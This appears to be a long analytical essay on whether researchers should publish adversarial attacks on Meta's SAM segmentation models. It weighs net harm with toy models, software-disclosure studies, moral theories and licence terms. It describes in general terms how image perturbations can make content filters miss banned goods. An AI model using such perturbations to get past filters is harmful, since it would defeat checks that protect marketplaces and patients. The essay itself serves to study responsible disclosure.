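Suppose someone publishes an attack on SAM3, and over the next year 40 sellers get banned goods past an online marketplace's filter. If 30 of them would have fooled the filter anyway, the paper is responsible for only 10 of the evasions. The net harm of a publication is the difference between the world with it and the world without it:

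net harm = harm with publication − harm without publication

Net harm can be negative. If the marketplace had responded to the paper by having staff check the photographs in which SAM3 found nothing, and only 12 sellers had got through, net harm would be 12 − 30 = −18, meaning that publication had prevented 18 evasions.

Measuring the effect of publishing an attack means comparing the harm that occurs if it is published with the harm that occurs if it isn't. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so at least one side of the comparison is always an estimate. It also isn't always harmful when an attack makes a segmentation model fail, since some people use these attacks to protect their own photographs.

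### Who gains from the knowledge?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on the same two factors, and on whether a remedy exists and will spread. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the general benefits of open science, so they treat the balance between the two as one input to a decision about publishing.

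Some attackers would have the knowledge anyway, since the weights are public and the basic attack method is years older than SAM. UCD and AdvPCS, the two attacks on SAM3, appeared about a month apart, so the idea can't be very hard to find for someone with the right training. But Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the most capable wrongdoers. Most people who want to fool a marketplace have no such training, and the limited evidence on real attackers suggests that they prefer simpler tricks.

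Publication matters most to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. The DarkSAM paper is a big help to someone who can run other people's software but couldn't have written it. It adds little for an intelligence agency's image specialist, who could have devised something similar, and its equations are no use to someone who has never run a program. Publishing a finished universal pattern, which can be applied to many different images, would help that last person too.

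Defenders differ just as much in what they learn from a published attack. Shevlane and Dafoe note that Facebook employs many AI researchers, which makes it one of the defenders most likely to discover a problem on its own. Meta, which owns Facebook and built SAM, probably learns less from an attack paper than a small firm that installed SAM3 last month. Tramèr and colleagues trace research on adversarial examples back to 2013, so even the small firm could have guessed that an attack was possible, but not how completely SAM fails or that one pattern works on thousands of photographs.

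A warning is most useful when defenders can act on it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is fundamental to a system or could be removed with a superficial change. SAM's weakness looks fundamental, because no defence tested so far reliably restores the masks. But developers can still change how their systems handle an empty result without needing a better model.

The remedy must then reach everyone who needs it, and users who downloaded the weights must each apply it themselves. Changing a procedure is easier than replacing a model that someone has spent months adapting, but a firm will only do it if someone there hears about the attack and takes it seriously.

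### Rules borrowed from software security

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after an argument about GPT-2, a model that generates text. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions for fear of misuse. It described this staged release as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also drew on computer security. The team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that studying the attack would help others prepare defences. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, and one of them criticised OpenAI's delay of several months, arguing that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month.

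These arguments can be sound for software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe object that people applied the same conclusions to AI without checking whether these conditions held. They describe criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

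Their main reason doesn't apply directly to SAM, because their examples involve attackers using AI to exploit a social habit, while here AI is the target and the weak point is in software. Although this sounds like ordinary computer security, it lacks the quick and complete fix that makes disclosure fairly safe in that field.

Master-key locks, another of their examples, are a better comparison. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of giving up the master-key system, which somebody would have had to do by hand in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal. Copies of SAM, like those locks, are widely distributed and share a flaw that remains until their owners replace them.

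### A model with invented numbers

A simple model shows how these factors combine:

expected successful attacks = exposed deployments × successes per deployment per year × years exposed

A deployment here is one organisation's working installation of SAM. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 deployments, that each suffers 0.01 successful attacks a year and stays exposed for three years, and that publishing the attack triples that rate.

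| Scenario | Calculation | Expected successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | 1,000 × 0.01 × 3 | 30 |
| Publication, no fix | 1,000 × 0.03 × 3 | 90 |
| Publication, full fix after one year | 1,000 × 0.03 × 1 | 30 |
| Publication, full fix after six months | 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 | 15 |

Publication therefore causes a net 60 extra attacks if no fix arrives, makes no difference to the total if a fix arrives after a year, and prevents a net 15 attacks if it arrives after six months. More generally, if publication multiplies the rate of attacks by m, the fix has to arrive within 3/m years for publication to cause no net harm. If publication makes attacks ten times as common, the fix has to arrive in less than four months.

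The model assumes that:

- nobody finds a fix within the three years unless someone publishes the attack
- a fix works perfectly and reaches every deployment on the same day
- the attack rate jumps at publication and then stays constant
- every successful attack does the same amount of harm
- the number of deployments doesn't change

The second assumption is the least realistic for SAM. If the fix arrives after a year but only half the deployments ever install it, there are 30 successful attacks in the first year and 500 × 0.03 × 2 = 30 over the other two years. The total is 60, twice as many as without publication. The first assumption also favours publication, because researchers might get a fix by telling Meta privately.

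The model leaves out deployers who read the paper and stop relying on SAM. If 200 of the 1,000 do so at once and nobody finds a fix, the expected number of attacks falls from 90 to 800 × 0.03 × 3 = 72. If attacks are spread evenly across deployers, about 667 would have to stop to bring the number back to what it would be without publication. That seems far more than an academic paper could persuade.

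But attacks probably aren't spread evenly. Suppose 100 of the deployments are unattended filters and suffer nine tenths of the successful attacks. Without publication, they suffer 27 of the 30. With publication, they suffer 81, and the other 900 deployments suffer 9. If 74 of the 100 filter operators start sending empty results to a person, and this stops the attacks on them, the total falls to about 30. Publication then breaks even with a tenth as many people changing their practice, as long as those people run the filters and the attackers don't move on to the other 900 deployments.

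Publication can also do harm by leading people to stop using a model. A wildlife project that gives up SAM3 because of a paper about adversarial attacks may lose months of useful work to avoid an attack that nobody would have tried. Net harm should include this loss, even though a count of successful attacks would leave it out.

### What happened when people published software flaws

Nobody has measured how publishing an attack on SAM changes the number of attacks. Such measurements exist for ordinary software flaws, mostly from the early 2000s.

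Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, so anyone who contacts them is probably an attacker. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some of the flaws were still secret at the start. Only 44 of the 328 attracted any attacks.

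Arora and colleagues compared newly published flaws with flaws that stayed secret and found that publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. But in a regression that controlled for the date and for differences between the flaws, publication added only 0.11 attacks per day, and releasing a patch for a public flaw also increased attacks, by 0.17. They think attackers learn something from patches. On average, the first attack came 16 days after publication if there was a patch and 40 days after if there wasn't.

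Publication increases attacks in all the estimates, but they differ on how much and on whether patches help. The honeypots also recorded only attempts. An attempt on a patched computer does no harm, so successful attacks could fall even while attempts rise.

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws that the finder announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately. According to their summary for LSE Business Review, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Immediate disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, a related study of 960 clients of a security company, found a slight fall in the total.

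This resembles the third row of the table, where a higher rate over a shorter period produces the same number of attacks. Attackers give up on a flaw when it stops working, so Mitra and Ransbotham infer from the earlier end of the attacks that disclosure also makes defenders act faster. They therefore don't conclude that private reporting is better. But both kinds of flaw in their study became known to somebody who could fix them, so the study compares two ways of disclosing a flaw and provides little evidence about keeping one secret.

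Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) makes the case for saying nothing. Disclosing a flaw leads to a certain cost, C_pub, from attackers who learn about it and strike before everyone has installed the patch. If the finder keeps quiet, there may be no cost at all. The danger is that a criminal finds the same flaw, with probability p, and uses it privately at a cost of C_priv before it becomes public anyway. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

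p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation would do a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, p has to be above 1/1.25, or 80 per cent. Rescorla thought the real probability of rediscovery was usually far lower. He examined the ages of 1,391 flaws to see whether programs run out of them as people find and fix them. He couldn't rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean that the supply is practically endless and that two people will rarely find the same flaw. He argued that even if every flaw is eventually found, people would rather suffer the damage later than now.

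Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, replied with evidence that different people do find the same flaws. From 2002 to 2004, Microsoft's security bulletins credited outsiders with finding 182 flaws. For 14 of these (7.7 per cent), two or three people had independently reported the same flaw before Microsoft released a patch. The true share is probably higher, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone.

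Ozment shows that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but 7.7 per cent is far below 80. Most patches took less than three months, so the chance of rediscovery over several years would be higher. If 7.7 per cent of the remaining flaws were rediscovered every three months, the total after three years would be about 62 per cent. This is a crude extrapolation. The people Microsoft credited were also not criminals, who may look for flaws in different places. Rescorla's argument is weaker but still holds, at least where private exploitation does little harm compared with public exploitation.

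Disclosure also affects how software companies behave. Ozment describes another study by Arora and co-workers in which immediate disclosure made companies more likely to release a patch, and quicker to do so. He also describes a model by Arora, Telang and Xu in which neither permanent secrecy nor immediate disclosure is best for society. Rescorla leaves out the possibility that embarrassment makes companies write safer software, because he found no good data on it.

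### Why open weights are different

Mitra and Ransbotham's finding that attacks end sooner after full disclosure is reassuring for software, where defenders end them by deploying countermeasures. SAM has no patch to install, so publishing an attack on it could bring an earlier rise in attacks without an earlier end.

Rescorla's inequality gives a less one-sided answer. He assumed that criminals can't exploit a flaw privately for long, citing an estimate of about a month, because they eventually attack a computer that somebody is watching. But an attack that makes SAM3 find nothing looks like an ordinary result in a filter or an unattended survey, so private use could continue for years. If this made C_priv three times C_pub, disclosure would be worthwhile whenever p was above 25 per cent.

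The size of p depends on what counts as rediscovery, which here should mean finding the same method. Two people will almost never compute the same pattern, but they may easily find the same method, as the two SAM3 papers suggest. It is much less clear whether criminals are likely to find it, because both SAM3 teams were researchers looking for publishable attacks.

An attacker also gains less from a perturbation than from a serious software flaw. A software flaw may let an attacker take over a computer, and often thousands of them remotely. A perturbation spoils the masks only for images the attacker manages to feed to the model. Criminals have had less reason to look for such attacks, so the increase that Arora and colleagues measured may be larger than anything a SAM paper would cause. The lack of a patch makes publication more dangerous than it is for software, but the smaller reward makes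 it less dangerous, and we can't tell from the software studies which effect is larger.

Patches matter because they shorten the time during which an attack works. A change in procedure, such as having a person check empty results, can do this too, so the absence of a patch shouldn't settle whether publishing an attack helps attackers more than defenders.

### The first warning and the tenth attack

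By September 2026 researchers had published at least eleven attacks on the SAM family, from Attack-SAM to AdvPCS. The first showed developers that a faint change to an image can make SAM miss an object, which gave them a reason not to let SAM make decisions without human review. Developers who already take that precaution learn little from a stronger attack, and those who ignored the earlier papers probably won't act on a new one.

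Publishing a new attack also adds less harm when older ones are available. An attacker will normally use the best pattern he can get, so a new paper helps him only to the extent that it improves on what he already has. UCD, for example, cut SAM3's average precision only 3 points further than GRAT, an older method, so a seller of banned goods who already had GRAT would gain little from it.

In the model, suppose the first paper raised the yearly rate from 0.01 to 0.03, and the tenth raises it to 0.031. Over three years, the tenth paper adds 1,000 × 0.001 × 3 = 3 successful attacks, compared with 60 for the first. It would break even if it led about 32 of the 1,000 deployers to stop relying on SAM. That is far fewer than the 667 needed for the first paper, but may be harder to achieve because the deployers easiest to persuade have already stopped.

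A paper's position in the sequence is only a rough guide, however, because a late paper can do a lot of harm or good if it changes who can attack or what defenders should do. The step from perturbations for single photographs to universal patterns came after the first attack papers and greatly increased the number of people who could use the results. The attack on SAM2 showed developers, who might have assumed otherwise, that the model's memory of earlier frames didn't protect it. UCD is barely stronger than GRAT, but the UCD paper's tests of SAM3 defences gave developers new information.

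Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not justify publishing a tenth attack by saying that it adds little to the previous nine, or that another group will publish it soon anyway. Researchers should instead ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If ten groups each publish because their own paper makes little difference, the combined effect can be large. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research by what it is likely to lead to, since later papers often remove the weaknesses that made an early one seem harmless.

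If another team really will publish the same attack next month, publishing it now does almost no net harm. That calculation is correct for a single paper, but calculating the effect of a rule that every team follows can correctly give a different answer. The effect of the rule is the better guide to what the field should do, because each team's forecast that others will publish is partly a forecast about people who are reasoning the same way.

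The field could publish attacks that reveal a new kind of failure and reject those that only lower a score. This would preserve most of the warning to defenders while giving attackers somewhat less to use. Tramèr and colleagues applied a similar rule when choosing which defences to break, picking only one if two relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. They also described how they had found each attack, because earlier papers usually showed only the final version and defenders hadn't learned how to test their own work. The attacks used well-known tools, so the paper probably taught defenders more than it taught attackers.

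By that standard, there is still useful work to do on SAM3. A paper that explained why UAP-SAM2 failed in one team's tests and succeeded in the other's would help developers judge whether older attacks still threaten their systems. Another universal pattern that lowers the score by two more points would help them much less.

### The best case for each side

The best argument for publishing is that people who run SAM can protect themselves without waiting for a patch, but only if they know about the attack. For example, a marketplace that filters images with SAM can immediately start sending any that return empty results to its staff for review. Without publication, a capable attacker could evade the filter for years, because the marketplace would assume the empty results were correct. Meta can't warn everyone who has copied the weights, so a public announcement is the only way to reach many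 of them.

One argument against publishing an attack is that the people who most need the warning are the least likely to see it. A firm that installed SAM3 to avoid paying for staff probably doesn't employ anyone who reads machine-learning papers, whereas an attacker has to find only one useful paper. The firm also doesn't need to know the method. It would be enough to tell the firm that SAM3 can miss objects in altered images, so an empty result doesn't prove that nothing is there.

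That reply is right about who reads the papers, but a warning without evidence is easy to dismiss. Managers often hear vague warnings about software, and a test in which SAM3's performance drops by two thirds gives them a better reason to spend money. Researchers can report such a test without releasing everything needed to repeat it, though how much they should release is a separate question. News reports and advice from suppliers can also carry the result to people who never see the paper.

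The best argument against publishing is that its harm may be permanent. The weights and the paper will stay in circulation, so the exposure will continue beyond three years if no fix arrives. Extending the model's period from three years to six raises net harm without a fix from 60 attacks to 120. Each new firm that adopts an unmodified SAM adds another target, while the effect of the warning fades as people forget it. Waiting leaves researchers free to publish later, whereas they can't undo publication if it turns out to be a mistake.

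Publishing an attack method may add few real attacks, because hardly anyone seems to want to carry them out, and the main attack papers cite no real case. If the true rate is 0.0001 successes per deployment per year instead of 0.01, tripling it raises the expected total over three years from 0.3 to 0.9, which is less than one extra attack. A single filter operator who adds a human check because of the paper might prevent more harm than that by catching SAM's ordinary mistakes.

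This reply is strong for now, given how people use SAM today, although nobody would report a successful attack on a filter. If marketplaces, insurers and public authorities start to rely on SAM3 to decide what a person never sees, attackers will have more to gain, and patterns that nobody wanted in 2026 will still be available to them.

On present evidence, publishing the first clear demonstration that a SAM version fails probably prevents more harm than it causes, because few attackers seem interested and deployers can respond without a patch. The balance is much less favourable for a later paper that mainly contributes a stronger, ready-to-use pattern. Such a paper gives deployers little reason to do anything new, and it most helps people who couldn't have made the pattern themselves.

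## Is net harm the right moral test?

Comparing the harm with and without publication settles whether to publish only if consequences are all that matter. Philosophers call this view consequentialism. As Kohno, Acar and Loh explain in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023), it counts an action as right exactly when no other available action has better consequences. A consequentialist would therefore count more than net harm, including the benefits of open science that Shevlane and Dafoe list as unrelated to security, such as economic growth and civilian involvement in research.

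Consequences are a sensible place to start. Thomas Douglas, in a chapter of *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), points out that everyone should agree that the possible outcomes of a decision matter, as do their probability and value. Whether anything else matters is controversial. He suggests using expected value (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, then summed) by default, unless there is a sound argument for departing from it. He also separates what makes a decision right from how people should reach it. Researchers may be poor judges of the risks of their own papers, so a consequentialist can tell them to follow a simple rule and calculate expected value only in hard cases.

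The main alternative to the net harm test is duty-based ethics, or deontology, which judges actions by what people owe one another and what rights they have. Its best-known source is Immanuel Kant, who held that we must treat people as ends and never purely as means. On this view, an action can wrong somebody even if it makes the world better overall.

### A case built to divide them

Kohno and his co-authors, two security researchers and a philosopher, designed cases in which the two approaches give opposite answers. In one, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant. The manufacturer has closed, so nobody can fix the flaw. Nobody will ever exploit it, and publishing it would teach the field nothing. The researchers must choose between telling everyone about the flaw and keeping it secret.

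If the researchers tell everyone about the flaw in the implant, some patients will refuse it or have it removed, and lose the ten years of life it would have given them. Others will keep it and fear an attack that never happens. A consequentialist would therefore keep quiet. But patients have a right to informed consent, so on the duty-based view the researchers must disclose the flaw, even if most patients would rather not know.

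Suppose several hospitals screen scans with an adapted version of the Segment Anything Model from a company that no longer exists, and the model catches tumours that doctors miss. Researchers find a perturbation that makes the model return nothing. The hospitals can't retrain it, nobody will ever use the attack, and other papers have already taught developers the general lesson. If the researchers publish, some patients will refuse screening and die of tumours the model would have caught, but if they don't, patients will agree to screening without knowing about the flaw.

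The disagreement depends on those assumptions. If a warning would lead the hospitals to have a doctor check the scans in which the model finds nothing, it could prevent missed tumours, and both approaches could favour disclosure. If publication would lead to real attacks, the duty-based answer becomes less clear, because Kohno and colleagues accept that the rights of the people attacked would then count too. Kohno and colleagues designed the case to produce a disagreement, so it shows that the theories can diverge, but not how often they do.

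### Harm that somebody else chooses

One objection to the net-harm test is that it counts other people's wrongdoing against the researchers. A seller who uses a published attack to get banned goods past a marketplace's filter chooses to do so, and the researchers are at most accomplices. If people are responsible mainly for what they do themselves, the researchers should give the seller's evasions less weight than the direct benefits of their work.

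Suzanne Uniacke, in another chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, gives the best reply. She argues that people are responsible for someone else's wrongdoing if they can reasonably foresee it and provide the means or opportunity. A bartender, for example, knows that one of his customers will eventually drive home drunk. He doesn't drive the car, but he has to take the danger into account when he decides how to act. He also has a stronger obligation than a passer-by to try to prevent the harm, because he helped make it possible.

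Researchers who release a finished universal pattern clearly provide the means, because the seller only has to add it to his photograph. It is harder to say whether they can foresee the misuse. Bartenders know from long experience that some customers drive drunk, but nobody has recorded an attack on a SAM user. Uniacke's argument therefore applies most strongly to a tool with an obvious use for cheats, and only weakly to a paper whose misuse would take skill and access that few criminals have. Even where the argument applies, the seller is still the main wrongdoer.

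Uniacke's argument also distinguishes publishing from keeping quiet. If a criminal finds the method himself, researchers who said nothing haven't given it to him. She notes that responsibility for harm someone fails to prevent is much more contentious. Under the net-harm test, harm from publishing and harm from keeping quiet count equally.

Suppose there are two marketplaces. The larger one reads the paper and adds human checks, and the smaller one never hears of it.

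| Successful evasions a year | Without publication | With publication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger marketplace | 20 | 2 | −18 |
| Smaller marketplace | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| Both | 30 | 22 | −8 |

On the net-harm test, the researchers should publish. But the paper enables 10 evasions and prevents 18, and many people think that enabling harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Douglas suggests that such views can fit into the expected-value framework as extra weights. If enabled harm counts w times as much as harm not prevented, publication is right only if

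10w < 18, or w < 1.8

Someone who thinks that enabling harm is twice as bad would therefore not publish the attack. Nobody has a principled way to choose w, but the calculation at least shows how much the decision depends on it.

### Foreseen but not intended

Most researchers who publish attacks don't want anyone to be hurt. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, gives this moral weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the traditional version permits an action with a good and a bad effect under four conditions:

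1. The action itself is good or at least neutral.
2. The person doesn't intend the bad effect.
3. The bad effect isn't the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The standard example of the doctrine of double effect compares two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, and the other attacks a military target knowing that the same number of civilians will die nearby. The doctrine forbids the first attack and may permit the second.

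Uniacke suggests judging what someone intends by asking whether she would have achieved her aim if the harm had unexpectedly not occurred. Researchers who publish to warn developers would still achieve their aim if nobody misused their paper. But someone who releases a ready-made pattern in the hope that a wave of attacks will shame Meta into hardening SAM3 is relying on those attacks to have victims. His plan therefore fails the third condition, even if it leads to a better model and less harm in the end.

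Critics such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon reply that a person's intentions show how well she reasoned but don't determine whether her action was permissible. If two researchers upload the same file, one to warn developers and the other to shame Meta, both uploads endanger the same people. Conference reviewers also can't see intentions. There is evidence that people are more likely to call a harm intentional when they already disapprove of the action, so a critic who calls an attack paper malicious may only be expressing dislike of it.

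The critics seem right about a publication rule, but a good intention still has implications that reviewers can check. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some risk or give up some benefit to reduce it. In Uniacke's example, a driver whose brakes have failed swerves towards one pedestrian to avoid hitting several children. The driver should at least sound the horn. Researchers have months to decide rather than seconds, so they have less excuse for overlooking a safer alternative. If a paper could warn developers just as well without a downloadable pattern, its authors should give up the extra attention the pattern would bring them.

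The fourth condition also limits how much a good intention can excuse. A researcher who publishes only to finish her doctorate doesn't intend any evasions, but earning the degree can't justify serious harm to other people.

### Making some people pay for others' safety

In the marketplace example, the smaller marketplace's customers are made worse off, without being asked, so that the larger one's customers can be safer. As Kohno and colleagues note, consequentialism can accept considerable harm to one person if others gain more. A duty-based critic would say that the researchers have no right to trade away the smaller group's interests.

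This objection is strongest in another of Kohno and colleagues' cases. Thieves steal and publish job applicants' private data from a company whose hiring software may be biased. Researchers could use the data to make hiring fairer for far more people, but the applicants have asked everyone to delete it. Under their Kantian analysis, using the data is wrong however many people it helps, because it treats the applicants solely as means.

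The hiring study needs the applicants' data, but an attack paper doesn't use the smaller marketplace's customers in that way. Its warning to the larger marketplace would work just as well if the smaller one had no customers. Keeping quiet also exposes the larger marketplace's customers to risk without their consent. If researchers needed permission from everyone whose risk might change, they could neither publish nor stay silent.

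These replies refute the claim that publishing merely uses people, but the customers can still object that it is unfair. Their objection is stronger if publication moves risk from one person to another than if it lowers the risk for each person. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation because it lowers the patient's own risk of dying. Similarly, if staff at every marketplace read the paper and evasions fall at all of them, no customer has much reason to object. But if evasions fall at one marketplace and double at another, customers of the second have good reason to object.

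Even when publishing an attack does more good than harm overall, it may hurt people who can't respond to the attack. Researchers should look for these people and try to protect them. This could mean explaining the problem to smaller firms in plain language, or leaving out a component that makes the attack easy for sellers. If the researchers can't protect them, a consequentialist would still publish, but someone who gives special weight to those left worse off might not.

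### Is there a duty to warn?

People can't make an informed choice about relying on a model if they wrongly believe it is dependable. A developer who knew about the flaw might add human checks, and a patient who knew might ask for a second opinion. Researchers who know about the flaw but don't disclose it are in effect making that choice for them. This argument doesn't depend on the number of attacks, and it also applies to SAM's ordinary mistakes.

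Uniacke's account of responsibility implies that researchers have a stronger duty to warn the people at risk once they publish an attack. Before publishing, they have only the general duty to prevent harm that anyone has on learning of a danger. Afterwards, some attackers may be using a method the researchers gave them, so the researchers have a special reason to warn. Uploading a technical paper does little to meet this duty if the people at risk will never read it. International humanitarian law sets a more useful standard for bombardment, requiring "effective advance warning" to civilians unless circumstances don't permit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that philosophers' examples of permissible bombing never mention this requirement.

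The best reply is that a warning can be a burden. When people proposed warning society about machine-written text, Shevlane and Dafoe answered that constant suspicion is tiring and may lead people to distrust true information too. Letting users "decide for themselves" doesn't empower them if they have no good options. A patient who learns that software can be fooled, but not whether her own scan is affected, might be in that position.

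Most developers who use SAM3 can act on a warning, for example by having a person check empty results, so researchers should warn them first. Hospitals are usually better placed than researchers to explain the risk to patients. The duty to warn does not require researchers to give everyone a working attack.

### Harm that nobody has observed

The arguments so far depend on an estimate of how likely misuse is. Economists since Frank Knight have distinguished risk, where people have reliable evidence for the probabilities, as with a coin toss, from uncertainty, where they don't. Attacks on SAM users fall mostly under uncertainty, since nobody has recorded one.

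One response is a precautionary principle. Steve Clarke, in Rappert and Selgelid, writes that there are at least 20 versions and distinguishes three kinds. Under the mildest, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Another puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under the strongest, even a small doubt about safety is reason to stop the activity if the worst case is serious enough.

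Applied to an attack paper, the strongest version forbids publication because someone might use the attack to hide tumours from a hospital's software. But it also forbids silence, because a criminal might find the same attack and use it for years without the hospital knowing. Clarke's main objection is that a rule like this forbids every option. People often miss this because they apply the rule to one option at a time, and because vivid dangers distract them from others. A published attack that makes SAM3 fail completely is more vivid than one that a hospital never discovers.

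A rule that puts the burden of proof on researchers is little better. They would have to prove that nobody will misuse their paper, which they can't do for any attack that works. Supporters of publication could equally demand proof that withholding the paper is safe.

A presumption in favour of free inquiry puts the burden of proof on those who oppose publication. Douglas gives the example of a rule that scientists proceed as if there were no risk unless there is a clear and present danger of misuse. He offers it as a shortcut for easy cases, with a fuller weighing for hard ones. Under this rule, researchers may publish an attack on SAM3 unless someone produces evidence that people are likely to misuse it.

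The presumption in favour of publication protects researchers' careers, but it also makes it harder for companies to suppress research. Companies have an interest in calling a flaw in their own product too dangerous to discuss, and if a speculative danger were enough to stop publication, any company could block a paper by describing one. Kohno and colleagues mention a lawsuit that kept a paper out of a leading security conference in 2013 and delayed its publication until 2015.

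The presumption's weakness is that evidence of misuse may never appear, because unnoticed attacks are not reported. People who follow the presumption would then take the lack of evidence as a sign of safety, just as people who favour strong precaution take it as a sign of danger. Any evidence that did appear would also come too late to stop the publication that helped cause the misuse.

Risk aversion doesn't settle the matter either, because staying silent about an attack on SAM is also risky. Douglas, by contrast, imagines a scientist whose paper has an even chance of a good result worth 100 and, independently, an even chance of a bad one worth −100, neither of which will happen if she stays silent. Publishing and staying silent both have an expected value of zero, so a cautious person in her position would stay silent.

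The mildest precautionary principle is compatible with free inquiry, and they work better together than alone. Researchers could publish, but the lack of recorded attacks wouldn't excuse them from taking easy precautions, such as warning developers early. Suppressing the finding altogether would need stronger evidence, since it would also keep the warning from people who could use it.

### Where the theories still differ

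For the most common decisions about SAM papers, the two approaches lead to similar conclusions. The table lists the usual conclusion under each, though philosophers on both sides would add exceptions.

| Case | Weighing consequences | Duties and rights |
|---|---|---|
| First warning about a new model, when developers can respond | Publish | Publish, and make sure the warning reaches those at risk |
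| Ready-made pattern that adds little to earlier warnings | Withhold | Withhold |
| True warning that would only frighten people | Stay silent | Tell them |
| Paper that lowers total harm but raises it for one group | Publish | Protect that group first, or perhaps don't publish |
| Attack that another team will certainly publish next month | Publishing now changes little | Researchers still answer for providing the means |

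In the first two cases, the theories agree for different reasons. A consequentialist would withhold the ready-made pattern because publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. On the duty-based view, publishing it would be wrong because the researchers would be giving cheats a tool without a good enough reason. People who disagree about moral theory can therefore support the same rule for most papers.

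In the last case, the other team's plans are a good defence if all that counts is the difference one paper makes, but a poor one if it matters whether the researchers gave the seller the tool he used. Similarly, a bartender who serves a drunk driver is at fault even if the bar next door would have served him.

The theories can also disagree about luck. In one of Kohno and colleagues' variations, researchers scan the internet to help get their paper accepted, knowing that the scan might crash other people's machines. No machine crashes. A consequentialist who looks only at actual results would not object, while one who looks at likely results may condemn the scan. On the duty-based view, the researchers had no right to expose others to that danger for the sake of a paper. Similarly, no attacks are known to have followed DarkSAM, but neither that record nor a later attack would by itself settle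 whether releasing its code was right.

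## What do the law and research-ethics rules allow?

Whether a researcher may test an attack depends more on whose computer runs the model and who could be harmed if the test goes wrong than on the attack itself. Computing a perturbation on a downloaded copy of SAM is unlikely to harm anyone, but adding it to scans in a working hospital could kill a patient.

| Where the test happens | Who bears the risk | Permission needed |
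|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model on the researcher's own computer | The researcher | The model's licence and the terms of any image dataset |
| The researcher's own account on a live service | The company and sometimes its other users | The terms of service or the company's agreement |
| Another organisation's system | That organisation and its customers | The owner's explicit permission, in advance |
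| Public roads or patients | People who never agreed to take part | The road's owner or the hospital, often a regulator and an ethics board, and the people themselves where possible |

The work reported in the SAM attack papers falls almost entirely in the first row. The researchers had little reason to do anything else, because a white-box attack requires the model's weights, and public datasets already include the reference outlines needed to measure mIoU. Shen and colleagues' informal trial on Meta's demonstration site is the exception and belongs in the second row.

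### What the licences permit

Meta released SAM and SAM2 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence with no clause restricting tests for weaknesses, so nobody needs further permission from Meta to attack them on their own computer.

SAM3 comes with more conditions. Meta's *SAM License* (2025) doesn't mention adversarial testing, but it grants the rights to use, copy and modify the model, which a tester needs. However, users must agree not to "reverse engineer, decompile or discover the underlying components" of what Meta supplies, or encourage others to do so. On a broad reading, this could cover a white-box attack, since the attacker studies how the model's internal numbers respond to each pixel. A paper explaining the method might then count as encouragement.

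A narrow reading is more plausible, because people usually reverse engineer software to recover something its maker has withheld, and Meta has published SAM3's code and weights. Meta also lets users fine-tune the model, which requires much the same calculation as an attack. But California courts would make the final decision, and one sentence expressly allowing security research would remove the doubt.

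Other clauses could surprise a researcher. Anyone who publishes research on SAM3 has to acknowledge using it. Meta also bars uses that trade controls prohibit, including military ones, so testing decals meant to hide army vehicles from drones could breach the licence. If someone brings a claim against Meta related to a researcher's use of the model, the researcher has to cover it. A marketplace that lost money because of a published pattern might sue Meta, and Meta might then make the researcher pay. The marketplace would probably lose, because it accepted the same licence, in which Meta disclaims all warranties and liability.

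Meta can end the agreement if a researcher breaches it, and the researcher must then delete the model. Meta can also refuse access to SAM3, even to researchers who would test it on their own computers. In *Reset of Rejected SAM 3 Access*, a user who wanted the model for academic robotics research asks Meta's team to reconsider a rejected request.

### Testing a live service

Suppose a researcher tests an attack on a photo-editing website by opening an account, uploading a perturbed picture of herself and clicking on it. If the model returns no mask, nobody else is harmed. Her main constraint is the terms of service she accepted.

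Those terms can be strict. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading generative AI companies' terms prohibit independent tests for most sensitive flaws, and that companies have suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. It also reports, from informal discussions with others in the field, that uncertainty leads researchers to choose less sensitive problems or share findings only with close contacts. The paper covers companies that run chatbots and image generators. A company that makes a photo editor may be less strict, but a researcher who breaks its terms could still lose her account or be sued.

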